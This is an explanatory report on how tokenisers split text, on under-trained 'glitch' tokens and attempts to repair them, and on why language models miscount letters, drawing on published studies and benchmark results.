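# Can general-purpose language models be trusted on input they mis-tokenise?

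## How text becomes tokens, and what it means for a model to read its input

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text. People call it general-purpose because the same model can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions. Well-known families include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the input text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number, and the model receives these numbers instead of the text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits, a punctuation mark or a single byte. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes up one byte, while most other characters take up two to four.

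Users rarely notice the conversion from text to numbers. It matters when a task depends on something the numbers don't show, such as the letters in a word, or when the model has learned nothing about one of the numbers. The reply usually sounds as fluent as any other, so the user has little warning. How far users can trust a general-purpose model on such input depends partly on how tokenisers work and partly on what it means for a model to read something.

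### From a string to a list of numbers

Most tokenisers first use a fixed pattern to cut the string into coarse pieces, usually at spaces and punctuation marks. The later steps work inside one piece at a time, so no token can extend across a cut, as *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenisers, explains. For example, a tokeniser that splits at spaces cannot hold "New York" as one token, however often the two words occur together (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026). According to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026), DeepSeek-3.2, Llama-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss split by pattern, Gemma-3 follows a simpler rule about spaces, and CodeLlama makes no preliminary split.

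Inside each piece the tokeniser uses only strings from its vocabulary, the full list of its tokens. CodeLlama's vocabulary has 32,016 entries and Gemma-3's has 262,144. The size is a compromise between keeping the vocabulary small and splitting text into few tokens. Anthropic's *Tokens*, an introductory lesson, shows this with the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." Using one token per character produces 20 tokens, which are slow and expensive to process. Using one per word produces only 4 but requires an enormous vocabulary. If the tokeniser can also use parts of words, it produces 5.

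A token's number is only its place in the list, so tokens 9906 and 9907 may have nothing in common. The model uses the number to look up the token's embedding, a row of numbers learned in training that represents the token inside the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and embeddings of 2,880 numbers each, so the table holds about 579 million numbers. The model uses a second table of the same size to compute its output, a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token based on those scores, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. At the end, the tokeniser turns the token numbers back into text.

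A model is trained only on token sequences from one tokeniser, and switching to another requires retraining. In Anthropic's words, a model "only ever learned what token 4062 means, not what 'quick' means".

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where systems then typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a way to handle all other words. The procedure starts with single characters (today usually bytes), counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

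A toy corpus from their paper illustrates the method. It contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (Their version also marks the end of each word, which the count here ignores.) The corpus uses ten different letters, which become the first ten entries. The most frequent pairs are e+s and s+t, which each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". When pairs tie, the method takes the one that comes first.

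| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New entry | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |

To encode a word, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The familiar word "low" becomes a single token. "Lowest" does not occur in the corpus, but the merges reduce it to two useful parts, "low" and "est". "Owl" is also new, and none of the four merges applies to it, so it remains three tokens, "o", "w" and "l".

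The 14 entries, numbered from 0 in the order they arose, are l, o, w, e, r, n, s, t, i, d, es, est, lo and low. "Low" becomes 13, "lowest" becomes 13, 11, and "owl" becomes 1, 2, 0. "Low" and "owl" consist of the same three letters, but you can't tell that from the numbers alone.

Less obviously, after the fourth merge, six of the 14 entries (l, o, s, t, es and lo) no longer occur anywhere in the corpus, because the merges have absorbed every instance. A model trained only on this corpus would therefore get no training on those six tokens. It would have trained on both tokens in "lowest", but on only one of the three in "owl". In a realistic corpus, single letters appear on their own often enough to avoid this problem, but merges can still absorb every instance of other fragments. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which had always been merged into "safeguard".

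### Why the same word can arrive in different pieces

A real tokeniser handles common and rare words much as the toy one does. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, reports that " trumpet" is one token while "flugelhorn" becomes " fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". The token for " trumpet" includes the space before the word. Because of such spaces, and because capital and small letters are different characters, a word's tokens depend on where it appears. In Cook's example, " world" inside a sentence is token 1917 and "World" at the beginning of one is token 10343. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* makes the same point with "red", "Red" and " red", and notes that token numbers differ between tokenisers.

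Even an invisible character can change how text is split into tokens. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, encode the unfinished proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the" for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The last token is 262, for " the". If the user types a space at the end, the tokeniser adds token 220, a bare space. In ordinary text, that space would be part of the next token, such as " one" (token 530). After a bare space, the natural continuation is "one" without a space, which is token 505 and has its own embedding.

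Tokenisers have special rules for splitting numbers. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cuts longer numbers into threes from the left, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". The value a token represents therefore depends on how many digits follow it. The token "133" stands for 133 in "133", 1,330 in "1337" and 13,300 in "13370". Llama 3 and OLMo 2 also group digits in threes, according to *SuperBPE* (2025). The SuperBPE tokeniser groups them from the right, so "1000" becomes "1" and "000", whereas grouping from the left gives "100" and "0". Other tokenisers give each digit its own token. How a tokeniser splits numbers affects arithmetic and forecasting from written numbers.

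Developers also revise tokenisers between versions of a model. When Anthropic changed the tokeniser for Claude Opus 4.7, it told users to expect 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text. The programmer Willison (2026) followed this change with a tool for counting tokens.

For any one tokeniser, though, the same complete string always gives the same tokens by default, and this division is called the canonical tokenisation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that a vocabulary with an entry for " cat" usually also has entries for the space, "cat", "c" and "at", so several token sequences decode to " cat". The alternatives to the default are called non-canonical tokenisations, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Vieira and colleagues count 78 ways to encode "Hello, world" for GPT-2, of which one is canonical. If all of a model's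 training text was tokenised by the default procedure, the model was trained only on canonical sequences.

### What "mis-tokenised" means

Tokenisers seldom make mistakes in the way the word "mis-tokenise" suggests. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) calls a tokeniser exact if encoding any text and then decoding it restores the original. OpenAI describes byte-pair encoding as "reversible and lossless" in the documentation for its tokeniser software, *tiktoken*. A vocabulary that includes all 256 possible bytes can represent any text, including scripts and symbols absent from the data used to build it.

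Some tokenisers, however, lose information. Some convert text to lowercase or strip accents before splitting it into tokens. Others replace whatever they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token. The toy vocabulary above would have to do this for "wolf", since it has no entry for "f". Altıntaş and colleagues cite T5, a Google model whose tokeniser cannot represent curly braces, which is a serious handicap with computer code. In all these cases, two different texts can produce the same token sequence, and no model can then tell them apart.

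When the tokeniser is exact, the fault lies in how the tokens fit the model's training and the task. Mis-tokenised input is therefore input whose tokens hide, distort or fail to convey something the task depends on, even if the tokeniser worked as designed. The same tokens may be adequate for one task but not another. A model that receives " fl", "ug", "el", "horn" has enough to identify the word as the name of a brass instrument. To count the letter "l", it must also have learned that " fl" and "el" contain one each. A person could look this up in the vocabulary list, but the model's input does not include that list. The model has only the embeddings and whatever it learned about spelling from its training text.

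### Four points at which reading can fail

The simplest failure is that the model never receives the data. An attachment goes missing, a template leaves out the passage that the question is about, or the tokeniser itself breaks. *KinyaMed* (2026), a study of clinical text in a language with little training data, describes what happens when someone copies a text classifier without its tokeniser files. The loading software raises no error and supplies a vocabulary of five tokens. The model still produces well-formed probabilities, but they reflect only its baseline for each answer, whatever the patient wrote. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares tokenisers across 22 languages, records a similar accident. A partly downloaded tokeniser loaded normally and returned zero tokens for every input, while the log listed it as active. A check for empty output would have caught this. *KinyaMed*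 recommends testing the vocabulary size and a fixed sample string whenever such a system starts up, especially if its operators cannot read the language.

Text can also reach the model as a token it never learned. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so a token can be common in that text but almost absent from the training data. Its embedding then stays close to its random initial values. Researchers call these glitch tokens.

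Even familiar tokens can leave the detail a task needs implicit. Examples are the letters of "flugelhorn", the value of a digit group, which depends on the digits that follow, and positions in a string. The model receives tokens in order, but they vary in length, so finding the tenth character depends on the length of each token before it. A model may be able to make the detail explicit, for instance by writing the word out letter by letter before counting, if it has learned the spelling.

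Finally, the input may arrive complete and in a convenient form but have no influence on the answer. Tokenisation doesn't cause this, but the result can look the same from outside. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) raised the problem for tests that give a model a passage and a question about it. The designers of such tests presume that the model combines the two to reach its answer. Kaushik and Lipton checked this by giving models only the question or only the passage. If a passage mentions that Paris is the capital of France and the question asks for the capital of France, a correct answer is not evidence that the model used the passage.

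These cases suggest a definition. A model reads its input when its output depends on the input in the way the task requires. If a change to the input changes the correct answer, the output should change to match; otherwise it should stay the same. For example, a sales forecast should change when someone replaces the sales figures with different ones, but not when someone adds a stray space. A forecast that shifts because of the space depends on the input, but not in the way the task requires. Since models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, the comparison has to be of how often each answer comes up over repeated runs.

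Reading in this sense is different from answering correctly. A model can read every figure in a column and still add them up wrongly, and it can give the right total for a well-known table that it never received. The definition concerns only how outputs vary with inputs, which an outsider can test, so it doesn't depend on whether models understand language.

### What success on other tasks can show

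A model that fails to read some input may do extremely well on other input, so how much evidence its past success provides about a new case depends on which inputs it was tested on. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Their example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to deliberately include variations of the input.

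Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, distinguish several kinds of generalisation, including from one task to another, from one language to another, and from edited prose to noisy internet text. A model's success at the first kind doesn't show that it can do the others. A thousand tests that all use clean, canonically tokenised text provide strong evidence about the range of tasks a model can do, but rather weak evidence about how it handles other forms of input.

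There is also a reasonable case for trusting models on such input. Training text is full of misspellings, odd spacing, serial numbers and mixed scripts, and a model may have learned to cope with them while learning everything else. General skills may help too, since a model that can plan its work can also decide to spell a word out first. The disagreement is about whether competence at tasks and competence with unfamiliar forms of input come from the same learning, and the answer may differ from one form to another. Common typing errors are frequent in training text, whereas a token that never appeared there has an untrained embedding, even if the model does well on other tasks.

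## Strings that a model cannot repeat

In September 2025 a researcher asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 replied "ആളുകൾ", which means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The reply was in the wrong language and script, but its meaning was close, so the model had probably extracted some of the word's meaning from the input.

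The word is a single token in the vocabulary of about 200,000 entries that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o. The researcher found it through gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, which has the same vocabulary. Anyone can download gpt-oss, look for unusual rows in its embedding table and try the corresponding tokens on GPT-5. The researcher sorted the rows by their norm, a measure of overall size equal to the square root of the sum of the squares of a row's 2,880 numbers. About 936 rows have norms near 2, whereas the largest norms exceed 200. Nearly all the rows with small norms belong to reserved entries or to bytes that hardly ever occur as separate tokens, so these tokens were probably absent from the training text.

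At the other end of the list, the English tokens with the largest norms are ordinary words such as " accordingly" and " code". In other scripts, the largest norms belong to Abkhaz and Armenian words and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites, such as "winning the lottery every day". It is unclear why these norms are so large. If the tokens had never occurred in training, their norms should have been as small as those of the 936.

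The researcher tested whether the models knew these phrases by asking five OpenAI models to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest norms and name its language, four times per token. The published table lists 49 of them. GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 tokens, wrong all four times on 19, and inconsistent on the other 12. All five models failed every trial on 11 tokens. Claude 4, which has a different tokeniser, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not hard to translate. Four trials are weak evidence about any one token, since a model that is right half the time will still fail all four trials one time in 16. But such a model would fail all four trials on only about three of the 49 tokens, whereas GPT-5 did so on 19.

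### How a vocabulary comes to include tokens the model never learned

Glitch tokens arise mainly when the text used to build the vocabulary differs from the text used to train the model. Developers often filter the training text more strictly, which may remove the pages that made a string common enough to become a token. The token still has a row in the embedding table, but it appears rarely or never in the training text.

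*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that training affects a model's two tables differently. In the input table, the model learns about a token only from text that contains it. If a token never appears in the training text, its row stays near its starting value unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly towards zero at each step. In the output table, every training step adjusts every row, so a token that is never the correct next token is gradually pushed towards a very low score. When a user types the string for such a token, the model therefore receives a row that carries almost no information, and it has also learned never to produce the one token that would repeat the string. It could still write the string in smaller pieces, but only if it knew the spelling.

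In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe how they came across the problem by accident. They were grouping the embeddings of early GPT-type models by similarity and looking up the token nearest the centre of each group. The same few odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these, it answered "distribute" to the first and "182" to the second. They then tried all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary on a version of GPT-3, rechecked the suspicious ones with ChatGPT, and found 374 problem tokens. They called 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were often fragments of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed instead of repeating, so that "ysics" came back as "physics".

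Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the weird strings came from the back ends of online shops, Reddit threads and game logs, which the training text may have left out. Land and Bartolo found good evidence for this by comparing models that share a tokeniser. They compared each token's embedding with those of unused tokens, or measured the embedding's size, and picked out the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. They then prompted the model to repeat each of these tokens, and counted a token as under-trained only if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

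| Tokeniser | Model | Model's training text compared with the tokeniser's | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | close | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | close | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | further removed | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | further removed | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | same dataset | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | same dataset | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 |

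All seven models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo differ in more than their training text, but the vocabulary alone can't explain a rise from 10 to 178. OLMo's developers could also supply the number of times each token occurred in training, which allowed a direct check. The rarer a token was, the more its embedding resembled that of an unused token, from tokens that never occurred to the most common.

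Some of these tokens come from a single file. StarCoder2, a family of models for writing software, has several long tokens built from a misspelt run of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum". Land and Bartolo traced them to one document that demonstrates how long a variable name can be in the programming language Java. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect group, came from a file of solutions to a word game. Byte-pair encoding counts how often a string occurs but not how many files it occurs in, so a string repeated thousands of times in one file can become a token as easily as one spread across thousands of files.

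Other glitch tokens are fragments left over from merges, like "safeguar". In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) trained a tokeniser on computer code and found "perty", "verride" and "urrent" in its vocabulary, which are pieces of "property", "override" and "current". OpenAI's vocabulary since GPT-4o has "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that software licences print in capitals. GPT-4o spelled this token as "Chanceability".

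In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label every token of more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The panel judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be pollution, mostly from gambling and pornographic sites. GPT-4o repeated 96.0% of the normal tokens correctly but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, an older model, repeated 100% of both. Its vocabulary has none of the polluted tokens, so it had to read those phrases in smaller pieces. Later models that use GPT-4o's vocabulary have the same problem. GPT-4.1 repeated 51.7% of the polluted tokens correctly, and o4-mini repeated 36.8%.

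When asked to explain the phrases, GPT-4o scored 88.0% on normal ones and 43.7% on polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo's score also fell, from 86.1% to 72.2%, so part of GPT-4o's much larger drop may come from the obscurity of the polluted phrases. This doubt does not apply to the repetition scores.

Zhang and colleagues explain these tokens slightly differently. They think the phrases did occur in the first and largest stage of training, in blocks of spam on otherwise normal pages, but not in the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. On one Chinese news page in a public dataset, a gambling token occurs 67 times, at the top and bottom. A model trained on such blocks would associate one spam phrase with another but have no practice in explaining or repeating either. This hypothesis would fit GPT-5's patchy knowledge of the phrases better than complete absence from training, though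 nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the training data.

Developers of new models can avoid much of the problem. Chizhov and colleagues changed byte-pair encoding so that it skips any merge found in too few software projects, or gives it lower priority. With a minimum of 20 projects, a Java tokeniser used 20,741 of its tokens on unseen code, compared with 19,585 for an ordinary tokeniser with the same vocabulary size. Small models trained with the modified tokenisers had substantially fewer under-trained tokens, but the change does not help a model already in use.

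### Testing every token, and repairing the failures

The most thorough survey so far, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models. It used three tasks introduced in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The model must repeat the token's text exactly, spell it out character by character, and state how many characters it has. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. The models gave one answer per task, without random sampling, and the Qwen models ran with thinking mode off.

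The failure rate ranged from 11.86% of the vocabulary for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% for Mistral-7B, with an average of 14.88%. Vocabulary size does not explain the differences, since Mistral-7B has the smallest vocabulary of the ten models, at 32,000 entries. Some of the tokens look harmless. In one example, a model received "fortawesome" as a single token and described a game about building forts. When it received "fort awesome", with a space, as normal tokens, it correctly described a library of icons.

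Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens in two models by deleting the final merge that creates each one, so that the tokeniser would split the text into smaller pieces. This raised the overall failure rate of both models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, the change caused about 10,300 new failures against about 8,100 repairs, and the overall failure rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

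Deleting a glitch token's merge can break normal tokens that depend on the same merge. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also uses it to build "Infrastructure", a normal token. Without the merge for "rastructure", the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on a word it had handled well. Deleting more merges to split the glitch tokens into still smaller pieces broke even more normal tokens.

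GlitchPatch leaves the merges alone. The tokeniser divides the text as usual, and a small program then looks for known glitch tokens and replaces each with other tokens that spell the same bytes. Models can often read such non-canonical sequences, though not always equally well, so the choice of replacement matters. For each glitch token the method lists the possible sequences of normal tokens, ranks them by a quick estimate of how often their parts cause errors, and tries up to eight of the best on 12 test questions about repeating, spelling and length. It scores each candidate as follows:

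score = (questions fixed ÷ 12) − 2 × (questions broken ÷ questions passed before) − 0.02 × (tokens added ÷ 8)

Suppose the model passes six of the 12 questions and fails the other six. One replacement adds two tokens, fixes five of the failures and breaks none of the passes, so it scores 0.417 − 0 − 0.005, or about 0.41. Another adds one token and fixes all six failures, but breaks two of the passes, so it scores 0.5 − 0.667 − 0.0025, or about −0.17. The first ranks higher, and the second would be rejected even if it were the only candidate, because a replacement needs a score above 0.05. The replacement must also pass three check questions, and then four more that played no part in the selection. If it fails those, the original token stays.

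On average across the ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens and cut the failure rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse when tested alone, since the program never replaces one. The best of three earlier methods, all of which alter the model's internals, repaired 70.73%. Preparing the replacements takes about 20 minutes to two hours on eight graphics processors, and developers must repeat the work whenever they change the model or its tokeniser. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens cannot be repaired this way because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can replace.

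The result is also the best evidence that the tokens themselves cause the failures, because the model and the text stay the same and only the tokens change. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo differ in many ways besides their vocabularies. The figure of 85.10% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the method chose replacements that succeeded at the same three kinds of task used to test it, though with differently worded questions. When Tang and colleagues simply split each glitch token into the two parts that its last merge had joined, they repaired only 38% to 44% on the three models they tried.

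They therefore also tested three tasks that the method had not optimised for. For each of five models, they picked 2,000 glitch tokens at random, including some that they had not managed to repair. The model had to answer a question about something whose name contains the token, copy a whole sentence that includes it, and complete code that uses it as a variable or function name.

| Task | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
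|---|---|---|
| Question about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Completing code | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 67.8% |

Copying a sentence is similar to the repetition test, but the other two tasks are not, and results on them improved by 25.6 and 15.7 points. A third of the answers were still wrong after repair. Some of those errors may be unrelated to tokenisation, since questions about obscure names are hard however the tokeniser splits the names.

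Almost none of this showed up in ordinary benchmark scores. Tang and colleagues ran all ten models, before and after repair, on MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). No model's average over the four tests changed by more than 0.025 percentage points. A single question can have that effect, since one question in a set of 1,000 changes that test's score by 0.1 points and the four-test average by 0.025. The mean over the ten models rose from 70.82% to 70.83%.

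There are two reasons for this. First, the tokens are rare in the benchmarks. Across all ten models, only 595 of 31,640 question attempts (1.9%) included one. Second, the answer seldom depends on them. The program made a replacement in 489 attempts, and the outcome changed in seven, five for the better and two for the worse. A word problem about a shopper with an odd surname has the same answer whether or not the model can read the surname. Someone comparing the repaired and unrepaired versions of a model by these four scores would see no difference, although the repaired version is much better at answering questions about things with such names.

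### How common the fault is

The failure rate of 12% to 20% of the vocabulary depends heavily on the definition of failure. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in *GlitchPatch* fail only the length test. Tang and colleagues argue that these are real faults of particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes that test. This is weak support, because a model may have learned a token's meaning well without learning how many letters it has. If repetition is the only criterion, the rate falls to between 6.8% and 9.6%. Land and Bartolo typically found rates of only 0.1% to 1%.

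| Model | Land and Bartolo: under 1% probability when repeating | Tang and colleagues: fails to repeat | Tang and colleagues: fails any of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | 556 (0.4%) | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 70B | 462 (0.4%) | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Mistral 7B | 53 (0.2%) | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

The two teams' results differ by a factor of 20 or more mainly because they define failure differently. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy in a single answer, so a model that turns "ysics" into "physics" fails. Land and Bartolo would pass the same token if the model gave it a probability of even 2%. They also left out tokens that contain only part of a character, which Tang and colleagues included. The teams tested slightly different versions of these models, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Nor can the fact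 that Land and Bartolo checked only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, because they found few more failures when they checked almost the whole vocabulary of OLMo.

The strict count is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many tokens a model has hardly learned, though Land and Bartolo acknowledge that it misses some that cause errors. The broad count adds word fragments that the model completes instead of repeating, and tokens whose spelling or length it gets wrong. "Infrastructure" illustrates the difference, because it failed the tests when split into three pieces that may each have been well trained. Of the tokens that Tang and colleagues sampled from the broad category for their three practical tasks, 70.7% caused a failure in at least one, so the category is not just an artefact of overly strict tests.

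How often such tokens occur in real text matters more to users. Li and colleagues found that they made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of all tokens in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, averaged over seven older models. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark results. If 2% of tokens were faulty and spread evenly, a question of 100 tokens would have an 87% chance of including at least one, yet only 1.9% of the attempts did. The most likely explanation is that the older models also failed the same three tasks on common tokens. Vicuna-13B, for example, could not spell "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and a few tokens that frequent would raise the total considerably. Barely trained tokens are undertrained because they are rare in text, so they should make up much less than 2% of ordinary prose.

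Glitch tokens are more common in some kinds of text than in others. They appeared in 7.6% of the programming tasks in HumanEval but only 0.6% of the word problems in GSM8K. A disproportionate number come from usernames, product codes, function names, website spam and words from languages with little training text. Someone working with an Abkhaz archive or an old software project could encounter them every day, while most users might never notice one.

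The evidence is thinner for the newest closed models, whose embeddings outsiders can't inspect. Tang and colleagues cite a user's report of GPT-6 repeating itself endlessly, but the report doesn't establish that a faulty token was the cause. They also cite Claude Opus 5's strange replies to the prompt "see the below", but those are ordinary words, and *Opus 5 Glitch Text* suggests that the model was continuing an unfinished prompt. Searching for faulty tokens by behaviour may help. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for tokens that leave a model most uncertain about what comes next, instead of relying on patterns in the embeddings, which vary between models. Its search still uses gradients, which normally require access to the model's internals.

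Anyone can test a particular string on a closed model by asking for an exact copy, as Land and Bartolo did with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The test is best repeated several times, with the string exactly as it appears in the real input, because a capital letter or a space in front may produce a different token. A wrong copy is a clear warning, but a model that copies the string correctly may still be unable to spell it or say what it means.

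## Counting letters and finding positions in a string

A model may have learned a token well and still have no easy access to its letters. For example, GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the occurrences of "r", the model must have learned how many each token contains (one, none and two), and must then add up those numbers.

The model also has to learn the spelling of the same word many times. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 forms of "strawberry", with and without capitals and after various punctuation marks, and finds 22 different tokens among them. GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 entries for "apple".

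According to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*, the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" spread on social media and technology forums in mid-2024 because some chatbots answered two. In April 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that "at long last" ChatGPT could answer it correctly.

Users replied by asking about "cranberry", which also has three r's. One posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one r. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports a test of both words on GPT-5.5, which got "strawberry" right but answered two for "cranberry". In one poll by the software company Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered three for "strawberry". In another, Opper's *How many r's in Strawberry?*, eight of 11 models answered three and the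 others two. These are single answers, so they are weak evidence of error rates. A model may also have learned the answer for "strawberry" from its training text, so a less famous word is a better test.

### Knowing the letters and counting them

Llama 4 Scout, one of the three models that answered two, first spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly and then miscounted. Spelling is therefore only part of the difficulty, and several experiments help show how much of it comes from spelling.

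Rabe and colleagues supplied the missing spelling directly to one of two small models, each with just under a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They trained both on the same text in the same order. The first model had ordinary embeddings, while the second model's embeddings also included information about each token's first 16 bytes and their order. The added information raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% on questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, and from 10.3% to 16.2% on questions such as "What is the third letter?" Since the tokens were identical, the lack of spelling information must have caused some of the errors. But the second model still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong, and neither model reversed any word correctly. Models this small do most things badly, so the share of errors caused by missing spelling could be quite different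 in a large model.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to give a letter count immediately, without spelling the word out. The right answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and most of the models did little better. They then trained simple classifiers to read the count from the models' internal activations. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were over 80% accurate in most layers, even on words they had not been trained on. In one Qwen model, the final layers pushed the answer towards "1" whatever the word was.

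This result shows that tokenisation doesn't destroy all information about letters. It doesn't quite confirm Datta and colleagues' suggestion that the models counted correctly and then discarded the answer, because the classifiers were trained to extract a count and may have done some of the adding themselves.

Models can also miscount when tokenisation hides nothing. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. Each item was a separate token, so spelling played no part. They lengthened the row step by step and recorded the point beyond which a model was wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. A model was nearly always exactly right below its limit, and its accuracy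 collapsed just above it.

Thinking mode made little difference. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan measured both ways, the median change was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Some of the 2026 models illustrate this:

| Model | Limit with thinking off | Limit with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 117 | 115 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 174 | 120 |
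| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 41 | 51 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41 | 53 |

A single measurement can be off by 20% to 30%, so most of these differences mean little. Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes help only if the model can connect each note to a place in the input. If a model has written "37" beside one "a" in a long row, it can't find that "a" again. An ordinary word has few letters, and most differ from their neighbours. Once a model has spelled out "cranberry", it can number the letters from one to nine. A limit of 50 or 100 items therefore can't explain a wrong answer about "cranberry", but it matters for a long run of zeros in a data file.

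A page of visible working is not good evidence that the model counted, either. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from the working. Right answers could also be unconnected to the working: one model's tally stopped at 93, and its trace then said it would settle on 198, which was correct.

### Words and random strings of the same length

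*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of such tasks. It tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks, five of which paired English words with random letter strings of the same length. The prompts contained zero, one or four worked examples, and the models had no code tool. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models that ran with thinking on, for prompts with four examples and with words and random strings combined.

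| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain a given letter? | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| How many characters does it have? | 96.2% | 100% |
| Does it read the same backwards? | 85.0% | 99.4% |
| Which string in a list is longest? | 69.0% | 99.8% |
| How many single-letter edits turn one string into another? | 29.8% | 89.0% |
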